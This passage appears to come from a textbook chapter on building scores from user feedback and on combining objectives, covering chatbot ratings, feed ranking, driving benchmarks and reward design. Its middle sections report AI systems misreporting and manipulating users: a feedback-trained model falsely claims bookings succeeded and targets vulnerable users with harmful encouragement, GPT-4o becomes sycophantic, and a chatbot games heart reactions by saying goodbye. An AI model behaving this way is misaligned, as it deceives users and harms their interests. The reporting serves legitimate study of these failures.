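| Return visits | Whether people came back | Days or weeks later | Which answer or ride brought them back, and whether they had an alternative |

Quick measures are plentiful, so companies tend to build scores from them and use slow ones to check that they chose well. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its chatbot. The researchers compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still using the chatbot in the second week. When the share of responses with a heart emoji was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs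 up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. The researchers controlled for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

Meta chose the heart reaction as its signal of user satisfaction, although only about one message in a thousand receives one. Users give hearts more often in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, so a score that relies on hearts reflects those conversations much more than, for example, questions about tax.

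### Why people keep using things they don't value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, but the host would have seen the same nearly empty bowl.

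In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. Until the considered self has had enough, it gets an average value of v from each item. Each item also takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q. The probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self is p, which the researchers call the content's *moreishness*.

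A visit then has two phases. The first lasts until the considered self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second, the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

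If the net value is negative, the considered self foresees this and the user doesn't visit. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its content increasingly moreish.

| p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (a visit would last 14) | 0 (a visit would be worth −4) |

The platform sees only the visit lengths in the middle column. Visits get longer with every change until the user suddenly quits, and the longest visits are worth nothing to the user. If the platform had instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.9 by making its content interesting for longer, visits would also last 10 items, but their net value would be 10. The platform cannot tell these two cases apart by visit length.

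Moreish content isn't always bad for the user in this model. If each item is worth 2 + p instead of 2, the user benefits from increases in p up to about 0.55. Further increases make the user worse off, though visits keep getting longer until p is about 0.9. Return visits are only a limited guide to satisfaction, because the user comes back whether a visit is worth 5 or 1.

Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so the failure doesn't depend on greed. They also assume that only the considered self's preferences count, a judgement about people that somebody who enjoyed an idle evening of videos might reject.

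### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Twitter's ranking algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people wanted the tweets it chose. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

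The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection of tweets and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. The first five rows come from the participants' own judgements of the tweets and of their feelings.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
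| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants liked the algorithm's selection only slightly better than the chronological feed overall, and they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets.

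The obvious remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. The researchers simulated this by scoring each person's twenty or so tweets 1, 0 or −1 for "yes", "indifferent" or "no" and keeping the top ten. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan, and fewer of them attacked a political group. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the new ranking removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new ranking did not significantly change what readers thought of either side.

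The ranking showed people fewer opponents, as they had asked. That counts against it only if the overall goal includes something beyond the reader's wishes, such as citizens hearing from both sides. In a further simulation, the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of those without hostility to opponents. This greatly reduced the hostile tweets without showing readers more of their own side than the other two timelines did.

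All the re-ranking was exploratory, and the choice of tweets was narrow because the algorithm had already picked about half of them for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find polite ones from political opponents that readers would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and data from one month cannot show lasting effects.

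### GPT-4o in April 2025

Chatbot developers face a similar choice of signals, and OpenAI misjudged it in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot *sycophantic*, or excessively eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

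OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update to ChatGPT combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

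Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, and this group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It gave the good test results more weight than the concerns of a few experts and released the update.

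The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This account comes from OpenAI, which admits that the launch was a mistake but is less certain why the model changed. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have contributed to sycophancy. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The account includes no weights and no experiment that removes one change at a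 time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The A/B test and the new reward signal both relied on whether users liked the answers, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the model had become sycophantic.

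### When the system can change the person who rates it

A chatbot can change what its users believe, and their ratings depend on those beliefs. A route planner has no similar influence over the length of a road. The taxi could also change its passengers' beliefs once the company lets it send messages. If it tells a passenger that a delay was unavoidable, the rating may go up whether or not this is true.

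In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They repeatedly let it talk to simulated users and trained it on their positive and negative feedback. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they gave poor feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who told it about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because they rewarded it for agreeing.

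Most real people wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tested a case where only 2% of the therapy users did. The model still learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could recognise them from background details in the conversation. Suppose 98 users in 100 give +1 for honest advice and −1 for harmful encouragement, and the other two do the reverse. Honest advice to everyone earns 96 points, but a model that can tell the groups apart can earn all 100. Making the vulnerable group smaller reduces the extra reward for treating it differently, but doesn't remove it.

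The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Adding conventional safety data to the training did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Filtering out conversations that a second model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, it stopped the model from lying but left it steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change.

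The users in these experiments were programs, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The results show what behaviour training can produce when feedback rewards it, but not how often real feedback rewards such behaviour. Paid raters should be harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

Studies with real people have examined milder behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The percentages below compare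 people who got the agreeable AI with those who got the critical one.

| Average rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People preferred the AI that left them less willing to make peace. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, so they don't seem to have noticed that it was taking their side. However, neither experiment included a neutral AI, and in the live chats the researchers told the critical one to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism putting people off. The experiments also measured what people intended to do about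 the conflict, not whether they later apologised.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used AI classifiers to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a theory of persecution or scripting every message to a partner. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand showing severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated, flagged interactions had a higher than average share of thumbs up. That doesn't prove users liked the distorting part, because a rating covers the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer.

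A smaller group of conversations contained signs that harm had already happened, and ratings reflected the harm that users had recognised. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, for example by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. It was still above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

This suggests asking people later, once they have seen the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) compares a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happens next. Immediate satisfaction with the models' recommendations was slightly higher for the first model, at 3.74 compared with 3.69. In hindsight, however, the first was rated 2.65 and the second 3.71, with regret rates of 64% and 23%, so choosing by immediate ratings alone would have selected the worse model.

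Waiting before asking users how satisfied they are helps when consequences reveal the mistake, as when a traveller arrives at the airport without a ticket. It helps much less when a user still believes a false theory a month later, or never apologised to a friend and still feels in the right. In those cases, the score needs evidence from someone other than the user.

### Keeping satisfaction in the score

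Satisfaction can mislead in many ways, but leaving it out and scoring only safety and accuracy would give a very high score to a chatbot that refuses every request, because it never gives a dangerous or false answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes applies here too, because a search that gets no credit for satisfying people will give up their satisfaction for any gain in safety or accuracy.

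Users also know things that nobody else does, such as whether an answer solved their problem. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Overruling users can also harm them. Sharma and his colleagues, who also worry about misleading approval, argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own values may disempower them even if it is meant to help.

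Meta's experiment gives some idea of how much weight an evaluation function can reasonably give user satisfaction. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which responses users would give a heart, and added its predictions to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
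|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages at the highest weight, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful. But users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn to people who hadn't finished talking. The researchers saw this repetition only at a weight of 0.3, and judged 0.1 a reasonable balance.

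The heart predictor also gave correct refusals low scores, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Removing such cases from its training data helped only a little, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. A satisfaction signal like this one needs to be combined with other terms because each measures only part of the goal.

A company can also use such a predictor to test new versions of a chatbot without training them on it. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts users gave. Han and colleagues would still combine the predictor with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mostly measures a positive tone.

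In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames sycophancy partly on training for user approval and engagement. As a different remedy, he recommends narrower applications with simpler measures that suit each task. This would work well for the booking assistant, because the company can check the airline's records to see whether a ticket exists. The user's rating could then cover what the records leave out, such as whether the assistant was clear and quick. No such record exists for advice about a quarrel with a friend, and the friend, who could say whether things improved, isn't asked to rate the advice.

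## Combining the measures into one score

When Meta's researchers gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 next to helpfulness and safety, they were using a *weighted sum*, the most common way to turn several measures into one score. The designer multiplies each measure x by a number w, its weight, and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Things that people want less of get a negative weight. Suppose the taxi company subtracts 1 point for each minute of a route and 2 points for each pound of toll. Search will then choose a route with a £1 toll over a toll-free one only if it saves more than two minutes, so the company is valuing a minute at 50p, even if nobody there has discussed that figure. This price is a *trade-off rate*, the amount of one objective that is worth one unit of another in the score. In a weighted sum, it is the ratio of two weights. Doubling every weight changes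 neither the trade-off rates nor the order of the routes.

### What a weight means

A weight makes sense only alongside the unit of the quantity it multiplies. If a programmer starts recording time in seconds and leaves the weight at 1, each minute takes 60 points off the score, and the taxi will spend up to £30 to save a minute.

Designers often remove units by rescaling each measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. The effect of each weight then depends on the range of values among the candidates. Say one route takes 20 minutes and costs £6, and another takes 30 minutes and is free. With a weight of 0.6 on time and 0.4 on cost, the quick route scores 0.6 and the free one 0.4. If a third route that takes 60 minutes and costs £3 is added, the quick route still scores 0.6. But 30 minutes is now three-quarters of the way from the worst time to the best, so the free route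 scores 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85 and search picks it instead. The weights and the first two routes are unchanged, but the third route has widened the range of times from 10 minutes to 40, so saving a minute is now worth 22.5p instead of 90p. A designer can prevent this by fixing the two ends of each scale in advance.

A programmer can't do much with the statement that safety is three times as important as speed. The programmer needs specific amounts, such as how many minutes a passenger would give up to avoid one hard stop.

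### Three plans

A candidate is *Pareto-optimal* if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on one. If all the weights are positive, the candidate with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, because any candidate that beat it in this way would have a higher sum. But some Pareto-optimal candidates never have the highest sum, whatever the weights.

The table shows three driving plans, each scored from 0 to 1 on progress and on safety margin. Progress has weight w, and safety margin has weight 1 − w.

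| Plan | Progress | Safety margin | Weighted sum | Product | Worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9w | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.9w | 0.10 | 0.1 |

All three plans are Pareto-optimal. The weighted sums of A and C always add up to 1.1, so the higher of the two is at least 0.55 and beats B's 0.5. A designer who wants the balanced plan, B, therefore can't get it by adjusting the weights, which only switches the result between A and C. Multiplying the two measures selects B, and so does scoring each plan by its worst objective.

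B lies below the straight line from A to C on a graph of progress against safety margin. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) calls the set of options that some weights can select the convex hull, which we can picture as a string pulled tight around the points. If B had scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would have been above the line, and any w between about 0.44 and 0.56 would have selected it.

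Whether passing over B is a mistake depends on what people want. A taxi that used A on half its rides and C on the other half would average 0.55 on both objectives, which is better than B. Someone who cares only about averages over many rides should therefore accept the weighted sum's result, but a passenger on one of the rides with a safety margin of 0.1 may not.

Each rule rests on assumptions about the measures. In a weighted sum, the trade-off rate is the same everywhere, so losing the last bit of safety margin lowers the score no more than losing the first. In a product, doubling the safety margin exactly makes up for halving the progress, and a zero on either objective makes the whole score zero. Changing a measure's units does not affect how a product ranks the plans, but moving its zero point can. If we add 2 to every score in the table, A and C come to 3 × 2.1 = 6.3 and B to 2.5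 × 2.5 = 6.25, so B loses. The worst-objective rule requires 0.5 for progress to mean the same as 0.5 for safety margin. It also ignores everything but the lowest score, so it would prefer a plan with 0.51 on both objectives to one with 0.5 and 1.0.

Instead of using a formula, designers can also compare candidates on one criterion at a time, in order of priority. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) compares runs by the pass-fail tests they meet before any finer measure, though it then trains a model to turn these comparisons into an ordinary reward.

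### When objectives can be valued separately

In a weighted sum, each objective adds to the score separately. A minute saved adds the same amount whether the ride is smooth or bumpy, cheap or expensive. This is reasonable for time and tolls, because a passenger who would pay £5 to save ten minutes on a smooth ride would probably pay about as much on a bumpy one. The assumption fails for comfort and collisions, because gentle braking is worth very little to a passenger who is seriously injured in a crash.

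A designer can test whether a plain weighted sum fits people's preferences by asking how much of one objective they would give up for a gain in another, then changing the level of a third objective and asking again. If the answer changes, the weighted sum does not fit.

Weighted sums face a stricter test when outcomes are uncertain. A passenger might have to choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either a fast, smooth ride or a slow, rough one, and the second gives either a fast, rough ride or a slow, smooth one. Both tosses give an even chance of speed and an even chance of smoothness, so any weighted sum of speed and smoothness gives them the same average score. If the passenger prefers the second toss because it rules out the slow, rough ride, no weighted sum of the two can express that preference.

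Shi and Knox use a weighted sum anyway. They cite earlier work that found such sums easy to compute with and generally sufficient, because designers can put any curvature into the measures themselves. This works in the three-plan example. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so equal weights on the logarithms of progress and safety margin select B. But when the value of one objective depends on another, as with comfort and collisions, the designer needs a measure that combines them.

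### A driving score, term by term

A driving benchmark that researchers now use widely combines multiplication and addition. In Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, software receives a moment of recorded driving and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then follows the plan while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The score is called PDMS, after the Predictive Driver Model, a planner that generates candidate paths and uses this kind of score to choose one. The formula is

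PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

and Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Whether the car causes a collision | 1 for none, 0.5 for hitting a static object such as a traffic cone, 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | Whether every corner of the car stays on lanes, junctions or parking areas | 1 or 0 |
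| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what the reference planner could cover safely | 0 to 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | Whether the car, if it carried on at the same speed and heading, would always be more than 0.9 seconds from hitting something | 1 or 0 |
| C, comfort | Whether acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within limits based on human driving | 1 or 0 |

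NC and DAC act as gates, because a zero on either makes the whole score zero. Here are four plans that pass both gates.

| Plan | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick but uncomfortable | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 9.5/12 = 0.79 |
| Slower and comfortable | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Full progress with a near miss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| No progress, safe and comfortable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

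Comfort has a weight of 2 and progress a weight of 5, so a plan that breaks the comfort limits has to gain more than 2/5 = 0.4 in progress to score higher. The quick plan gains only 0.3, so it scores lower than the slower one. TTC has the same weight as progress, so avoiding a near miss adds the same amount to the score as going from standing still to the full safe distance, which is why the last two plans tie.

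These rates correspond to different distances in different scenes. If the reference planner could safely cover 40 metres in four seconds, breaking the comfort limits raises the score when it gains more than 16 metres. In slow traffic, where the planner could cover only 10 metres, a gain of just over 4 metres is enough. And because comfort is scored as pass or fail, a plan that has already broken one limit can brake even harder without a further comfort penalty.

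Hitting a static object halves a plan's score, so the size of the penalty depends on how well the plan does otherwise. An otherwise perfect plan loses 0.5, more than the 0.42 it would lose by making no progress at all, while a plan that would have scored 0.4 loses only 0.2. A plan that hits a cone will usually fail TTC as well, because the car has to pass through the last 0.9 seconds before the impact. Its best score is then 0.5 × 7/12 = 0.29. A plan that avoids the cone and passes TTC scores at least 5/12 = 0.42, even if it brakes uncomfortably and makes no progress, so search would prefer it. But search would choose the plan that hits the cone and scores 0.29 over a comfortable plan that narrowly misses the cone, fails TTC and covers a tenth of the safe distance, which scores 2.5/12 = 0.21.

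Like limits, the gates are meant to stop some failures from being traded off against other goals, but they give the same score to very different failures. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by putting one corner over the kerb, swerving scores 0, the same as hitting the pedestrian.

Some trade-offs also return when researchers average the score over many scenes to compare driving systems. A system that hits a pedestrian in one scene out of 100 loses at most 0.01 from its average. It can make that up by covering about 2.4 percentage points more of the safe distance in each scene.

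PDMS also has no term for running red lights. Dauner and colleagues tried one, but label errors often made it look as if the human drivers had run a light, so they dropped the term. A plan that runs a red light without a collision or a near miss therefore loses no points for it.

Dauner and colleagues took the weights 5, 5 and 2 from the Predictive Driver Model planner and a 2023 competition. They consider these weights robust because the top three entries in their own 2024 competition would have kept their places with equal weights. But equal weights can still change which of two plans scores higher. The plan with full progress and a near miss would score 0.67 and the quick but uncomfortable plan 0.63, the reverse of their order in the table.

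Rankings of whole systems may be more stable partly because the systems hardly differ on comfort. A measure on which nearly every system gets full marks has little effect on the order, however large its weight. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for systems that drive from camera images. Most passed the comfort test in every scene, while average progress ranged from 63% to 92%.

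### Setting the weights

Decision analysts often use *swing weighting*, which asks people to compare improvements across each measure's full range. The designer describes to a passenger a ride that is as bad as possible on every measure, say 35 minutes, £20 and very jerky, and asks which measure she would most like to move to its best level. That improvement gets 100 points, and she rates the others against it. Suppose she gives 100 to cutting the time to 15 minutes, 60 to a smooth ride and 40 to cutting the price to £8. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for time, 0.3 for smoothness and 0.2 for price.

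Under these weights, a minute is worth 0.5/20 = 0.025 and a pound 0.2/12 = 0.0167, so she would pay £1.50 to arrive a minute earlier. If that sounds wrong to her, she can change her points. If the longest ride took 25 minutes instead of 35, the improvement in time would be half as large and should get 50 points. A passenger who still gave it 100 because "time matters most" would unintentionally double the price she puts on a minute.

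A company can also express every measure in money. Pathare and colleagues do this for a simulated driverless lorry. The score adds the trip's revenue on arrival and subtracts the cost of driver time by the second, energy by the kilowatt-hour, and any collision. With these prices, the cheapest constant speed on an empty road is 24 metres a second (about 87 km/h), at which driver and energy costs for a three-kilometre trip total €3.68. Above that speed, the extra energy costs more than the driver time saved.

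Wages and electricity have market prices, but injuries and frightened cyclists don't, so someone has to invent prices for them or take them from courts and insurers. If a score counts costs but not collisions, crashing can look cheap. When the lorry study plotted driver cost against energy cost, it had to leave out every way of driving that led to a crash, because a lorry that crashes early stops adding to either cost.

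People who struggle to name a price may find it easier to choose between two rides. Shi and Knox use such choices to narrow down the weights, and pick each question so that the answer rules out about half of those still possible. For example, if only time and money matter and a minute is worth between £0 and £4, the designer first asks whether the passenger would pay £20 to save ten minutes. If the passenger says yes, a minute is worth between £2 and £4, and the designer next asks whether they would pay £30. After ten answers, the range is less than half a penny wide.

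With more measures, the possible weights fill a region in several dimensions, and each answer cuts off part of it along a plane. The method finds a central point of the region and constructs a pair of hypothetical rides whose comparison cuts the region through that point. The number of questions grows roughly as the number of measures times the logarithm of the precision required.

Shi and Knox see it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other, since the method never asks a question that earlier answers have settled. But this also means the method cannot detect a mistake. If a passenger who values a minute at £2.40 carelessly says no to the first question and answers truthfully from then on, the method will estimate the value at £2.

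The method also cannot reveal that a weighted sum is the wrong form. Suppose someone prefers the balanced plan B to both A and C. Choosing B over A leaves only weights on progress below 0.44. All of these rank C above B, so that comparison counts as settled and the person is never asked about it.

Another approach is to choose the weights only after seeing what each set leads to. Pathare and colleagues trained a single driving policy that takes the weights as an input, ran it with 500 different sets and plotted the resulting costs, so that an operator can choose a result instead of a set of weights. Kirby and colleagues' driving software predicts each part of PDMS separately for every candidate path, so users can change the weights, for example to favour progress, without retraining the model.

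### Trial and error

Most designers write some numbers, look at the resulting behaviour and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers then gave 30 people with training or research experience in the field, most of them PhD students, an hour to design a reward for a very small task.

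An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The aim is for it to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The designer sets the reward by choosing only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for at least some positions of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite corners.

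One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. These numbers seem to rank the states sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps without risking a trip to the food. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants had judged states one by one like this, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A weight on something that happens at every step has to allow for the number of steps.

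Testing didn't reliably catch such errors, and it also led to *overfitting*, where a reward works well with the learning algorithm the designer used but badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the discarded reward kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps over 5,000 training runs, compared with about 1,000 steps for the submitted one.

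A larger computer experiment showed the same sensitivity. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned the task from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These results all come from a single toy task, but a taxi company would have many more numbers to choose and no exact measure of success to check them against.

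People without this training have similar trouble. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people videos of simple robot and driving tasks and asked them to specify the behaviour they had seen, once by listing the facts that should be true at the end (a goal) and once by scoring combinations of facts and actions (a reward). In this main study, 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards were wrong. People often listed something that was true only halfway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. In two follow-up studies, one with videos that pointed out such changes and one with a simpler way of entering rewards, about a third of the specifications were wrong with either method. Writing rewards took nearly twice as long as writing goals in the main study, and most people found goals easier.

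Another 15 people did the reverse, choosing which of three videos matched a given specification, and were right more than 90% of the time for both goals and rewards. Picking from three videos is easier than writing numbers, and these tasks had few facts and no randomness. Still, the results suggest that a designer should show people what the search would choose under a set of weights, as well as asking them for the weights.

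### Adding one term at a time

Trial and error is more informative when the designer changes one part of the reward and reports what happens to every measure. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with a driving model that chooses among 16,384 fixed paths and learns only from rule-based rewards. They judged it by EPDMS, which extends PDMS with gates for traffic lights and driving direction and with terms for staying in lane and keeping successive plans consistent. All figures below are out of 100, and higher is better.

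| Reward in training | No at-fault collision | Progress | Consistency of successive plans | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

With only safety rewards, the model avoided collisions but made slow progress, because nothing rewarded it for moving forward. Adding a progress reward raised EPDMS by more than ten points. Some of that gain is expected because EPDMS itself counts progress, and the higher score doesn't establish whether the model would drive better on a real road. The progress reward also made the driving smoother, before the researchers added a comfort reward.

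The collision score fell slightly at each step. The points lost to collisions rose from 1.4 to 2.2, an increase of more than half, while EPDMS rose by 13.3. A 0.8-point drop in the collision score could come from chance variation between training runs. If the drop is real, it isn't visible in the total because the gains in progress and comfort are much larger.

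## Whether one number can be enough

Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether a single score can express every goal, given the right formula, or whether some goals have too many sides for one number to capture.

### Two views of reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, holds what researchers call the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, add a hypothesis about where intelligence comes from. They argue that a machine maximising even a simple reward in a rich enough world would need perception, language, social skills and the other abilities that make up intelligence. They give the example of a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger but still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them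 and mislead rivals about the hiding places.

Silver and colleagues see no special difficulty in many-sided goals. In their view, one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, a trade-off between now and later, or an attitude to risk. People who can recognise what they want but cannot define it can supply the number by rating the result. The group regards learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward, and expects a solution to the general problem to cover it.

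Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse that argument. A *scalar*, or single number, is a list with one entry, so a method that handles a list of rewards also handles a single reward, but not the other way round. They object that a weighted sum can never select some Pareto-optimal candidates, such as the balanced plan B in the three-plan example, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. A learner that receives only the total also has little information to help it adapt when priorities change. If it has recorded time, tolls and comfort separately, it can work out at once what to do when tolls start to matter twice as much.

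Their other evidence comes from biology. Animals pursue food, water, company and freedom from pain, and the relative value their brains give each one changes with the situation, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence against fixed weights, but a single score can also make the value of food depend on hunger. Plan B is also an objection only to weighted sums, since multiplying the scores selects it. Strict priority is a more serious objection, and answering it requires an exact account of which preferences a number can represent.

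### When a single number exists

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing between gambles, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and set four conditions, or *axioms*, on the choices.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them | The company can decide whether saving a minute justifies a slightly higher chance of frightening a cyclist |
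| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A passenger who prefers quick to cheap and cheap to smooth also prefers quick to smooth |
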